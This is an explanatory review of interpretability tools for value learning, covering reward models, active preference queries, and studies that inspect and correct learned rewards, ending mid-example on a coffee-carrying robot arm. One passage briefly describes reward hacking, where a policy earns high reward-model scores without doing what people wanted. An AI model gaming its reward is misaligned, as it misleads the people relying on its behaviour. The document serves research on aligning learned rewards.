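# Interpretability tools as feedback for systems that learn human values

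## How a system learns what people want, and what inspecting it could add

Value learning is artificial intelligence research on systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote. Interpretability is a separate branch of research that builds tools for examining the inside of a trained system and working out what its outputs depend on. In value learning, human judgements take money and patience to collect, and a system can draw the wrong lesson from them. An interpretability tool might show which judgement to ask for next, which answers to correct, or what the system has wrongly learned to value.

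### Rewards, reward models and policies

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. The right behaviour is hard to write down in advance because people differ on how far the cup should stay from the laptop, and on whether it should pass close to someone's face to avoid the keyboard. The robot therefore has to learn from its user. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates this scene with four properties that matter (distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays) and four objects that don't, including an apple and a fork. Measurable properties like these are called task features. A programmer supplies some of them, and the user can teach others by hand. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a person teaches "distance to the laptop" by starting the arm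 over the middle of the laptop and moving it away until it is far enough.

A reward function turns the features into one number, higher meaning better. Merker and colleagues multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results along the path. Take a simplified version with two features, each measured in units of ten centimetres at the closest point, and a user for whom the laptop matters twice as much as personal space:

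reward = 2 × (distance to laptop) + 1 × (distance to person)

Path A passes 40 cm from the laptop and 20 cm from the person, and scores 8 + 2 = 10. Path B passes 20 cm from the laptop and 50 cm from the person, and scores 4 + 5 = 9. This user should slightly prefer A.

The robot starts without those weights. It has to estimate them from demonstrations, in which the user guides the arm, or from preference queries, which show two paths and ask which is better. A reward function that a system has estimated from human judgements is a reward model. With two weights it is a pair of numbers that anyone can read. For language models it is usually a large neural network. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes the common design: a language model with an extra output that gives each reply a single score, fitted to pairs of replies that people have compared. A further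 system, the policy, does the acting or the writing, and training adjusts it to earn high scores from the reward model. This two-stage recipe goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves.)

The human answers, the reward model and the policy can each go wrong on their own, so it is useful to distinguish them. The options the user compared might never have differed in distance to the person. Even if they did, the fitted reward model might depend on something else. The reward model might also be right, but a badly trained policy could still spill the coffee. Asking the user more questions would supply the missing comparisons but would not fix the policy.

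People don't answer preference queries like calculators. Somebody who slightly prefers A will sometimes pick B. The Bradley-Terry model, which most of this work uses, makes the probability of a choice a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1, as between the two paths above, gives 0.73, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Fitting a reward model means searching for the weights that make people's answers most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every path changes no prediction, and no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. The formula also explains inconsistent answers only by how close the paths' scores are. As Merker and colleagues note, it contains no model of attention, so it can't account for a user who was watching the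 laptop and never looked at the person.

### Choosing the next question

The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. In active learning, the system chooses its questions so that it needs fewer of them. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presented an influential version for robotics. Its system generates pairs of trajectories for a simulated car and asks about the pair whose answer should rule out the largest volume of possible reward weights. The system learned the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

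Volume removal has a flaw, though, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved two years later: a question with two identical options scores as high as any question can. They proposed expected information gain instead. Suppose the learner holds several hypotheses about the user's weights, and each hypothesis predicts some probability p that the user will pick A. Then

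expected information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way outcome, 1 bit at even odds and 0 bits at certainty. H(average of p) measures how unsure the learner is about the coming answer. The average of H(p) measures how unsure the user would be even if the learner had the weights exactly right, and no learner can profit from that part.

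In a simple example, two hypotheses are equally credible. In one, the user cares mostly about the laptop, and in the other, mostly about the person. For one pair of paths, the laptop hypothesis predicts "A preferred" with probability 0.9 and the person hypothesis predicts it with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each hypothesis by itself leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The answer is therefore expected to provide about 0.53 bits of information about which hypothesis is right. If the user picks A, the probability of the laptop hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%. For a second pair, both hypotheses predict 0.5. The average and its entropy are the same as before, but each hypothesis by itself also leaves a full bit of uncertainty, so the answer provides no information (1 − 1 = 0). Volume removal gives both questions the same top score because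 it uses only the averages.

The choice between volume removal and information gain affects how easy the questions are to answer. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot that is unsure how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, splits the range in half and asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. These speeds are too similar for the user to choose between. Information gain favours questions on which the hypotheses disagree and the user has a clear view. In simulations, it led to faster learning than volume removal, and people who worked with a real robot found its questions easier. It also lets the robot decide when to stop, which is when the information gain from every remaining question is smaller than a set penalty for asking it.

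This method depends on the hypotheses the learner already holds. If they all give the distance to the person a weight near zero, they will predict the same answer to a question about it, so the expected gain will be close to zero and the learner won't ask the question. The formula measures how much the hypotheses disagree, not how far they are from the truth. Merker and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem. When a robot starts from imperfect demonstrations, its distribution over weights inherits their errors, and it uses its early questions to correct them.

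### Two rewards that fit the same answers

The main reason for looking inside a learner is that human answers can fit more than one reward. Suppose people compare replies from a chat assistant, and in every pair one reply is both polite and helpful while the other is neither. One candidate reward gives 2.2 points for politeness and nothing for help, and another does the reverse. Both assign a probability of 0.9 to people preferring the better reply in every pair, so another thousand comparisons of the same kind would give no information about which reward is right. The two will also have the same preference accuracy, the share of held-out human choices that a reward model predicts correctly, as long as the held-out pairs come from the same pool.

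They part company over a curt reply that solves the problem and a charming one that doesn't. The politeness reward predicts that people will choose the charming reply at 0.9, the helpfulness reward predicts it at 0.1, and a single answer is suddenly worth 0.53 bits. If nobody asks, the difference may first surface in the policy, since training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including combinations that were rare or absent in the comparisons. A tool that showed which property the reward model uses could point to the missing comparison before that happens. (Some pairs of rewards agree on every comparison anyone could pose, and for those no question will help.)

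In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built two classes of images, each five pixels by five. In one class, the four corners were always the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle were always all different colours. In the other class, neither rule held. A network could reach high accuracy by using either rule, but it learned the corner rule from every random starting point they tried. A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several copies of a network from different starting points and see where they disagree. That method would have given no hint of the second rule here, because the copies would have agreed.

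### Correcting a learner's reasons

Ross and colleagues worked in a tradition that developed separately from research on robot rewards and studies classifiers of images, text and medical records. They describe a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. The hospital's records accurately showed that patients with asthma did better, but this was because they had received better care, which made the pattern dangerous for the model to learn.

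Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. A person marks the parts of training examples that should not matter, and training minimises the usual prediction error plus the squared sensitivity of the output to those parts. On the tiny images, marking the corners made the network switch to the top-middle rule. This required marking about 5% of the examples, or only 50 images when every training batch included some of the marked ones. At intermediate penalties the network used a mixture of both rules, so a network doesn't always learn just one rule.

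In a harder test, Ross and colleagues put a grey patch in one corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% on test digits without patches. Penalising sensitivity to the patch brought the test score back to that level. Accuracy on data with the same flaw doesn't reveal this problem, and they warn against tuning on it. Preference accuracy has the same weakness when the held-out choices contain the same coincidences as the training choices.

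In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) made the remedy interactive and combined it with active learning. The learner picks an example, predicts its label, and shows the user which parts of the input drove the prediction. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the irrelevant parts, and the program adds copies of the example with those parts changed and the label kept the same. On clothing images with the same sort of patch, adding one such copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. Training accuracy fell from 98% to about 92%, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have chosen the worse model.

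Seventeen students also watched a system learn to sort small images, in three sessions with identical examples and predictions. Without explanations, 6 of the 17 believed the system had learned the right rule. When the explanations converged on that rule, 11 did, and when they never converged on it, 2 did. The sample was very small, but only the explanations differed between sessions, so they changed the students' judgement of what the system had learned.

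These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers planted the patches themselves, and Teso and Kersting simulated the corrections and assumed that they were complete and free of error. Corrections also did little for one type of classifier, which could keep using both rules at once. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues later applied the approach to a real scientific task in *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (2020), where scientists revised networks that relied on confounding factors in images of plants. Those scientists knew what a plant disease looks like. Values are harder because the user is the only authority on how much personal space is worth and may never have thought about it, so nobody can mark the irrelevant parts in advance.

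Ross and colleagues have a partial answer for cases where nobody knows the right reason. They train a network, record which inputs it is most sensitive to, and train another with a penalty for sensitivity to those inputs. Each round gives a model that is accurate for different reasons, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. On the tiny images, this found the second rule without any human marks. On the digits, the models stopped relying on the patches after one round, although by the last round some of them had gone back to using them. They suggest labelling the examples on which the resulting models disagree. This may be the paper's most useful idea for value learning, because it supplies a rival hypothesis when all of an information-gain learner's own hypotheses agree.

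### From a readout to a better question

Put the two traditions together and they give a loop, which runs as follows for the coffee robot.

1. Inspect. An engineer measures how strongly each feature moves the learned reward. Suppose the readout shows a reward that rises steeply with distance from the laptop and barely changes with distance from the person.
2. Diagnose. Perhaps the user really doesn't mind. Perhaps the pairs of paths never differed in that distance, or the user answered some of them carelessly, or the tool is wrong. Checking the pairs is cheap: if the distance to the person hardly varies across them, they could not have taught the robot anything about it.
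3. Ask, relabel or retrain. Missing comparisons call for a new query, with two paths that differ in their distance to the person and in little else. Careless answers call for relabelling. If the comparisons were good and the model ignored them, retraining with a penalty or with extra examples is the thing to try.
4. Test. The engineer collects fresh comparisons on which the right reason and the wrong reason predict different answers, and watches what the policy does. A second readout from the same tool is weak evidence, since retraining may have changed what the tool picks up without changing what the reward depends on.

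A serious alternative to the loop is to skip the inspection and put the effort into asking people more questions. A fair trial holds the number of human answers fixed and compares questions suggested by a readout with questions chosen at random or by information gain. Even a perfectly accurate tool can fail this test if the ordinary method would have reached the same questions anyway.

### Tools for looking inside

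When the reward is a short list of weights, researchers can inspect it by reading the list. A neural reward model has millions or billions of numbers that mean nothing individually, and researchers have four basic kinds of tool for inspecting it.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. If the probe can distinguish polite replies from rude ones, the activations carry that information, though the reward may not depend on it.

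A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. People then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "apology". The name is a guess, and the reconstruction always loses some of the information in the activations.

Attribution divides an output among the inputs or components that contributed to it, without changing the network. The simplest form is the gradient, which Ross and colleagues penalise. It measures how much the output would change for a small change in each input, and calculating it takes about as much computation as running the model once. The gradient can be close to zero far from the boundary between two classes, so a small gradient doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant.

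Intervention means changing something inside the network and measuring the effect. A researcher might switch off the "apology" feature and see whether the score of a reply falls. This tests more directly than the other tools whether the score depends on the feature. But it can push the network into states that no real text would produce, so researchers may learn little about how the network behaves in ordinary use.

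In the polite-or-helpful problem, a probe would probably detect both properties, since a capable language model represents both. Finding out which one the system rewards takes attribution or intervention, or simply scoring a curt but helpful reply.

### Active preference learning for language models in 2026

Language models have pushed active preference learning towards very large pools of text, still with the aim of needing fewer labels. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* says it could cut annotation costs by 80%, but gives no derivation. It says the gains should be largest when the budget is under 10,000 comparisons and the pool of candidate pairs is large and varied. Exact calculations are infeasible for a network with billions of parameters, so the method taught in the course treats the model as linear in the features of its last layer. It then uses a classical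 criterion, D-optimal design, to pick the comparisons that most shrink the volume of uncertainty about the weights.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, think the learner should instead aim to identify the preferred reply in every pair. If its confidence interval for the difference in reward lies wholly above zero, the preferred reply is already clear, and further labels on that pair are wasted however wide the interval is. If the interval includes zero, the pair is worth labelling even when the interval is narrow. They report that their method is more sample-efficient than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

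Zhao and Jun advise querying near-ties, while Bıyık and colleagues consider a tie a bad question, because their aims differ. A system learning the user's weights can skip a pair if every hypothesis predicts even odds for the two answers, but ranking every pair in a pool correctly requires settling the close ones too, which may take many noisy answers. Zhao and Jun's guarantees also assume that some setting of the weights on the given features describes human preferences correctly, so choosing pairs well can't make up for features that leave out what people care about.

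*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents a system for collecting preference data with less reliance on human annotators. Its impact statement warns that the method may amplify biases in prompts, annotators or automated judges, and that stronger reward models may worsen reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what people wanted. It recommends monitoring for "reward-model failures", which can't be detected by counting how many labels the method saves.

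These methods are stronger alternatives to inspection than the polite-or-helpful example suggests. A D-optimal rule would tend to favour the curt but helpful reply, because that comparison lies in a direction the earlier ones never covered, and nobody would have to name politeness or helpfulness first. This requires that the last-layer features distinguish the two properties and that the pool contain such a pair. Sadigh's system could construct trajectories for its queries, while a learner that picks from a fixed pool of replies can only use what is there. If every helpful reply in the pool is also polite, the rule cannot select the comparison it needs, and somebody has to notice the gap and write a curt but helpful reply.

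## Checking learned rewards in small simulated worlds

In 2020, researchers began looking inside learned rewards for gaps like this, using simulated worlds so small that they already knew the right answer. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied interpretability methods for neural networks to rewards. As far as they knew, earlier work had applied these methods only to policies. They expected rewards to be easier to understand than policies. "Get to the airport" is simpler to describe than every turn a driver makes on the way, and the difference should grow as policies become more capable. They also wanted to tell a wrong reward from a badly trained policy, which is hard from behaviour alone.

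### A grid and two Atari games

Their simplest world is a grid of 11 by 11 squares. An agent moves around the grid and earns 1 point when it covers the goal square. In a version called CoinFlipGoal, the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward network receives greyscale images of the grid from before and after a move and predicts the reward. Michaud and colleagues trained it on the true rewards for an expert policy's moves rather than on human judgements. The training data therefore had no human errors, which should have made the reward easier to learn than it would be in practice.

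They then calculated the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to every pixel and displayed the results as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have larger gradients. The correct rule is to find the goal in the "before" image and check whether the agent covers it in the "after" image. But almost all the bright pixels were in the "after" image, so the network couldn't be using that rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere after the move and 1 otherwise. Both rules give the same answers in CoinFlipGoal, because the goal disappears from view when the agent covers it.

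They tested this guess with handmade images and found that the network had learned to penalise visible goals. When they removed the goal, the network predicted a reward close to 1, although the correct answer was 0. When they put goals in both corners and the agent on one of them, the network predicted about 0 instead of 1. With many goals on the grid, it predicted a large negative number.

Single-pixel gradients suit a grid in which each object is one pixel. In an Atari game, a ball or a submarine covers a block of pixels, so the researchers used occlusion maps. They blurred one region of the screen, recorded how much the predicted reward changed, and repeated this across the screen to produce a heat map. Blurring removes information about the exact position and motion of objects. Several more elaborate methods they tried, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, performed poorly.

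In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it highlighted the score display. Seaquest updates the score as soon as the player earns points, while Breakout updates it one step later. The Seaquest network could therefore predict the reward just by detecting a change in the digits. Removing the score from the screen made the Seaquest predictions much noisier but didn't change the Breakout predictions, so the maps had correctly shown which network depended on the score.

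### Wrong numbers, good behaviour

Policies trained on the learned reward with the grid shortcut earned almost as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward, even in a new world with goals in both corners. Someone who had seen only these maps would probably have expected both shortcuts to ruin a policy. In the new world, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative everywhere else. These values are wrong, but reaching a goal is still the best thing the agent can do. To find a case where the shortcut would be disastrous, Michaud and colleagues had to imagine an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object.

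For the Atari games, they compared policies trained on the true reward with policies trained on the learned one, and measured how much true reward each earned:

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 |

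The Breakout reward depended on a sensible feature, yet its policies earned only 39% and 35% as much as policies trained on the true reward. The Seaquest policies earned 41% with the score shown and 58% with it removed. The results have no error bars, so some of these differences may be chance, but the maps didn't predict which policies would perform poorly.

Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency maps treat all changes in the output as equally important, while a policy depends on how the reward ranks courses of action. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every gradient ten times larger but doesn't change the best behaviour. A tiny change may be enough to swap the rewards of the best and second-best states, and that can change the policy's behaviour. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and handmade inputs to test them, and they warn that a reward that looks fine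 under these tools could give engineers a false sense of security.

### Simplifying a reward before reading it

If many different rewards produce the same behaviour, an engineer can choose the most readable one before inspecting anything. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, developed this idea using potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell had introduced in 1999. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ, called a potential, to each state of the world and changes the reward for every move:

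new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor, the value now of a point that arrives one step later. Along a path, the additions cancel out because each move adds the potential of the state it enters, and the next move subtracts it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the policy doesn't affect where it starts. (If the path ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The additions therefore don't change which policy is best, even if the rules of the world change.

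In a corridor of three squares with γ = 0.9, an agent starts in square 1, moves one square at a time, and finishes when it reaches square 3. The plain reward is 1 for entering square 3 and 0 for any other move. With potentials of 2, 5 and 0 applied to the three squares, the first step right earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and the step into square 3 earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4. The last column of the table uses different potentials (0.9, 1 and 0), which make the average size of the three rewards as small as possible.

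| | Plain | Tangled | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 1 to 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Step from 2 back to 1 | 0 | −3.2 | −0.19 |
| Step from 2 to 3 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Total, straight to the goal | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Total, turning back once | 0.729 | −1.271 | −0.171 |

Under the tangled rewards, every path from square 1 scores exactly 2 points less than under the plain reward, so going straight to the goal still beats turning back by 0.171. Anyone who read the tangled rewards one by one would wrongly conclude that the system had learned to punish reaching the goal.

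Jenner and Gleave's program searches for the potentials that make a learned reward simplest. It only needs to query the reward, so it works on any kind of network. They tried two measures of simplicity. Sparsity favours rewards that are mostly close to zero, and smoothness favours rewards that change little from one move to the next. In the corridor, the smallest version is easy to read as "don't turn back", but it no longer shows where the goal is. Jenner and Gleave suggest making several versions and letting the user choose.

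The main test used a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 on a single square. This reward was disguised with potentials based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. The program recovered something close to the original each time. It also worked on a reward that favoured a diagonal path.

The method worked less well on rewards that a system had learned from simulated demonstrations or comparisons. Those learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, although the goal was often somewhat easier to see. Those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave took this as evidence that the systems had learned something different from the true reward, since shaping would have removed a superficial difference. The method did better on mountain car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth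 to climb out of a valley. It helped most when the simulated comparisons gave credit for partial progress, as people's judgements often do.

They judged readability from plots and didn't run a user study. They also point out that potential shaping can make a reward easier or harder to train on, so a policy trained on the original reward might behave differently than the simplified reward suggests.

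### Explaining a reward with two paths

Plotting the reward for every possible move is only feasible in a tiny world. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead shows two short paths that start from the same state, along with the average reward for each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets 4 points and a car that swerves gets 2, so the user might guess that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. These pairs serve the same purpose as Michaud and colleagues' handmade images, but a program generates them, and the agent could have taken both paths.

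The program rates each pair on six criteria. The rewards should differ a lot, the paths should otherwise be similar, and the pair should show something that earlier pairs didn't. The alternative should also be realistic and short, and start at a point where the choice of action matters. A tree search tries out sequences of actions and keeps the pair with the best weighted score. A faster method makes a few deviations from the original path and then lets the policy continue.

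Wehner and colleagues tested this in a grid representing a burning building, where an agent has to rescue seven people and reduce the fire. They learned the reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations. In place of a human reader, they trained a neural network on 800 pairs of paths to predict the learned reward for new paths. The paths were described by 46 handmade features, such as the time spent using an object. The network predicted best when trained on pairs from the tree search and worst when trained on random pairs. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the faster method. The correlation between the network's predictions and the learned reward never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions explained at most 36% of the variation.

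The test is only a rough guide to whether the explanations would help a person. Few people would study 800 pairs, and someone who can predict a reward may still not notice that it is wrong. Correlation also ignores shifts and changes of scale, but potential shaping can lower it without affecting behaviour. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one noisy reward in one environment, without human users. They add that short paths did little for the network but may matter more to people.

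### Correcting the reward with REVEALE

A year earlier, in 2023, *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, introduced REVEALE, a framework for correcting a reward as well as inspecting it. In the paper's example, a self-driving car learns from a driver who always stops for people crossing the road with dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own, and four rewards fit equally well: stop for pedestrians, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, and stop for any object, including a plastic bag. The driver means "pedestrians or dogs". If the car learns "pedestrians with dogs", it may not stop for a stray dog.

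In REVEALE, a human tester asks the car to explain its reward in a situation from the training data, such as a person walking a dog. The car gives the reward and an attribution for each feature. A low value for "dog" reveals the error, even though nobody has shown the car a dog alone.

1. Learn. The program uses ranked pairs of paths and a version of the Bradley-Terry model to calculate how probable each candidate reward is. It selects the most probable one.
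2. Verify. For each test situation, the tester sees the reward and its attributions and approves or rejects them.
3. Compare. After a rejection, the program shows the explanation from another plausible reward. The tester picks the explanation that is closer to the right reasoning, or writes out the correct attributions.
4. Update. The program rules out every reward whose explanations conflict with the tester's feedback, and the process repeats until every explanation passes.

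When the reward is a neural network, the last step becomes a penalty for explanations that disagree with the feedback, similar to the one Ross and colleagues used for classifiers.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient is the list of weights. A tester who writes out the correct attributions once has therefore specified the whole reward, but this requires doing by hand what value learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that each choice halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices would eliminate more than 99% of them. This assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which they say may not hold in practice.

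They tested REVEALE in five small worlds whose training data were misleading or incomplete. DogWalk is the driving example. In WaterWorld, water is always in the same squares during training but not in the test, and in LavaLand the training data contain no lava at all. In AVNav, a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception also tend to have bad accident records. In CoinRush, coins and enemies have fixed colours during training, but these can change in the test. The table shows the average true reward that policies earned in the test worlds, over 60 runs. The explanations were either gradients with their signs or saliency maps, which show only the size of each gradient. Feedback on both kinds consisted of choices between pairs of explanations.

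| World | No explanations | Signed gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

REVEALE with signed gradients came close to the best possible result everywhere except AVNav. Collecting more ranked paths from the same source stopped improving accuracy after 128 paths for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks, because the extra paths didn't include any new kinds of situation. REVEALE's gains came from adding comparisons between explanations, 64 for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

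In DogWalk, saliency maps correctly showed that dogs mattered but not whether the reward for encountering one should be positive or negative, and the resulting policies did much worse than policies trained with no explanations. The same pattern appeared in an earlier workshop paper, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's *REVEALE* (2023), where policies averaged −13.5 with saliency maps and −6.1 without explanations. The later paper concludes from its accuracy results that any type of explanation improves on the older methods, but its DogWalk figures for average reward contradict this.

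These experiments don't show that REVEALE would work with real people. Neither paper reports any human participants, and the feedback apparently came from a program that knew the true reward and made no mistakes. The experiments also didn't compare REVEALE with asking the same number of ordinary questions about new situations. For example, an engineer could have described a dog alone in the road and asked whether the car should stop. REVEALE's advantage is that nobody has to think of that situation in advance, but the tester has to recognise a bad reason in a list of numbers. Mahmud and colleagues leave combining the method with active learning to future work.

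### What a known reward made possible

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the true reward. Michaud and colleagues could therefore show that the grid network's rule was wrong, and Jenner and Gleave could check whether their program had recovered the original reward. Mahmud and colleagues could calculate the right explanation for every test situation and score the final policies. The worlds were also simple enough that researchers could train new policies with little compute and, in most cases, name every relevant feature beforehand.

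A household robot or a chat assistant learns from people's choices, which may fit more than one reward no matter how many it observes. In a large neural reward model, attribution can also disagree with intervention. In both cases, there is no true reward in the code to check against.

Some later research has used explanations to build rewards for language models rather than to check them. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses explainability methods to turn sparse rewards, such as a single score for a whole reply, into more detailed feedback. It cautions against an existing approach that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention, because attention to a word may not reflect how much that word affected the score. In this kind of system, any error in an explanation goes directly into the training signal.

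## A robot that asks about what its teacher neglected

Two papers from 2026 give part of the REVEALE tester's work to a robot, which checks its own lessons for things the teacher neglected and then asks about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows how to find the neglected features and has the robot request more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same researchers in October, uses that diagnosis to choose better preference queries. The coffee robot in the opening example comes from this second paper.

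### Neglect and indifference

Suppose a user guides the arm through ten demonstrations. The cup passes the laptop at a distance of 38 to 42 cm every time, but its distance from the user ranges from 15 to 70 cm. The user may not care about personal space. Or they may care a great deal but have been too busy keeping the cup upright to show it. The earlier paper expresses this with a formula for how probable each demonstrated path is:

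P(path) ∝ exp(sum over all features of attention × weight × feature value)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The weight is how much a feature matters to the user, and attention is how consistently the user acted on it while teaching. The formula contains only their product, which is zero whenever attention is zero. The demonstrations then look exactly as they would if the user didn't care about the feature. The robot can't tell these cases apart by analyzing the same demonstrations further, so it has to ask.

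The robot can still work out which features to ask about. A feature varies more from one demonstration to the next when the teacher neglects it than when the teacher controls it. The normal amount of variation depends on the feature, because the tilt of a cup and the distance to a laptop have different scales. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated teachers who attended to every possible combination of features (16 combinations for four features) and recorded how much each feature varied with and without attention. The program compares the real demonstrations with these records and selects the set of neglected features that best accounts for the variation.

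Features that don't matter also vary widely, because people moving a coffee cup don't pay attention to its distance from a fork. To avoid asking the teacher about the fork, the program asks a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. It then sorts the features into well taught (the laptop), underspecified (the person) and irrelevant (the fork).

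Both steps can fail. The language model judges for a typical person, so it may discard something this user cares about. Low variation also doesn't always mean good teaching. If the user happened to stand well out of the way in all ten demonstrations, the distance to the person would barely vary, and the program would probably class it as well taught. Merker and colleagues mention constant features as a cause of poor teaching, but they test for high variation. The calculation also treats the features as independent and assumes that the teacher's attention doesn't drift during a session.

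### Asking for another demonstration

In the earlier paper, the robot names the neglected feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. The program then treats the new demonstrations as evidence about that feature and little else, and the old ones as evidence about all the other features.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, asking about neglected features recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen ones. Neglecting a feature didn't always cause a problem, though. When the simulated teacher neglected the height above the table, the robot did well from the start because paths that satisfied the other three goals also happened to stay low.

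Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation. In another, it first carried the cup along the path it had learned to prefer, and in the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Only naming the feature improved the learned reward, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test paths. The learned reward got worse in the other two conditions, by 0.018 and 0.016. People who had watched the robot move often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

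Most of this benefit came from how the program interpreted the demonstrations, rather than from better demonstrations. When the researchers weighted every feature equally in all the demonstrations, those given after an explanation also made the result worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The explanation still matters in practice, because without it the program has no reason to assume that people attended to the right feature.

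Participants also interpreted the wording of the robot's explanation differently. Some took its uncertainty about the laptop as a request to keep the cup as far from the laptop as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than they had been without the explanation. So people can give contradictory answers even when the robot's diagnosis is correct.

### Editing the robot's belief

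The October paper objects that asking for more demonstrations relies again on someone who already struggled to give good ones. Choosing between two paths is easier than demonstrating one. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) had already combined the two methods. The robot forms a first estimate from demonstrations and then refines it with preference queries. But the standard version of this approach treats the demonstrations as reliable for every feature. If the cup happened to pass close to the person in most of the ten demonstrations, the robot may conclude that the person likes it close.

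Merker and colleagues correct this before the robot asks anything. The robot's belief is a probability distribution over the possible weights, and the program edits it according to the list of features:

| Feature | Example | Belief after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | The estimate from the demonstrations, unchanged |
| Underspecified | Distance to the person | Flat: no weight is favoured over another |
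| Irrelevant | Distance to the apple | Concentrated near zero |

To make the edit, the program draws many sets of weights that fit the demonstrations and summarises them as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a precision for each weight. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a high precision means a narrow bell. The program then sets the mean and precision to 0 for each underspecified feature, which makes its distribution flat, and leaves the well-taught features unchanged.

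For irrelevant features, the mean is 0 and the precision is

precision = c × τ

where τ is the median precision of the well-taught features. The program asks the language model about each feature ten times, and c is the share of answers that call it irrelevant. If eight out of ten do, the belief is 80% as precise as for a typical well-taught feature. The edit also removes correlations between well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant features, so a mistake about the person no longer affects the estimate for the laptop.

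The robot then picks the query with the highest expected information gain, as in Bıyık's method. It is now most uncertain about how much the distance to the person matters, so it asks about that without anyone telling it to.

### What a bad start costs

Two robots with the same formula and the same user can assign very different values to the same question. Suppose both know that the reward weight for the laptop is 0.6. The weight for distance to the person is either +0.8, meaning the user wants the cup kept away, or −0.8, meaning they want it close. The user's rationality is 2.5. This number multiplies the difference in reward before it enters the Bradley-Terry formula, and a higher value means more consistent answers.

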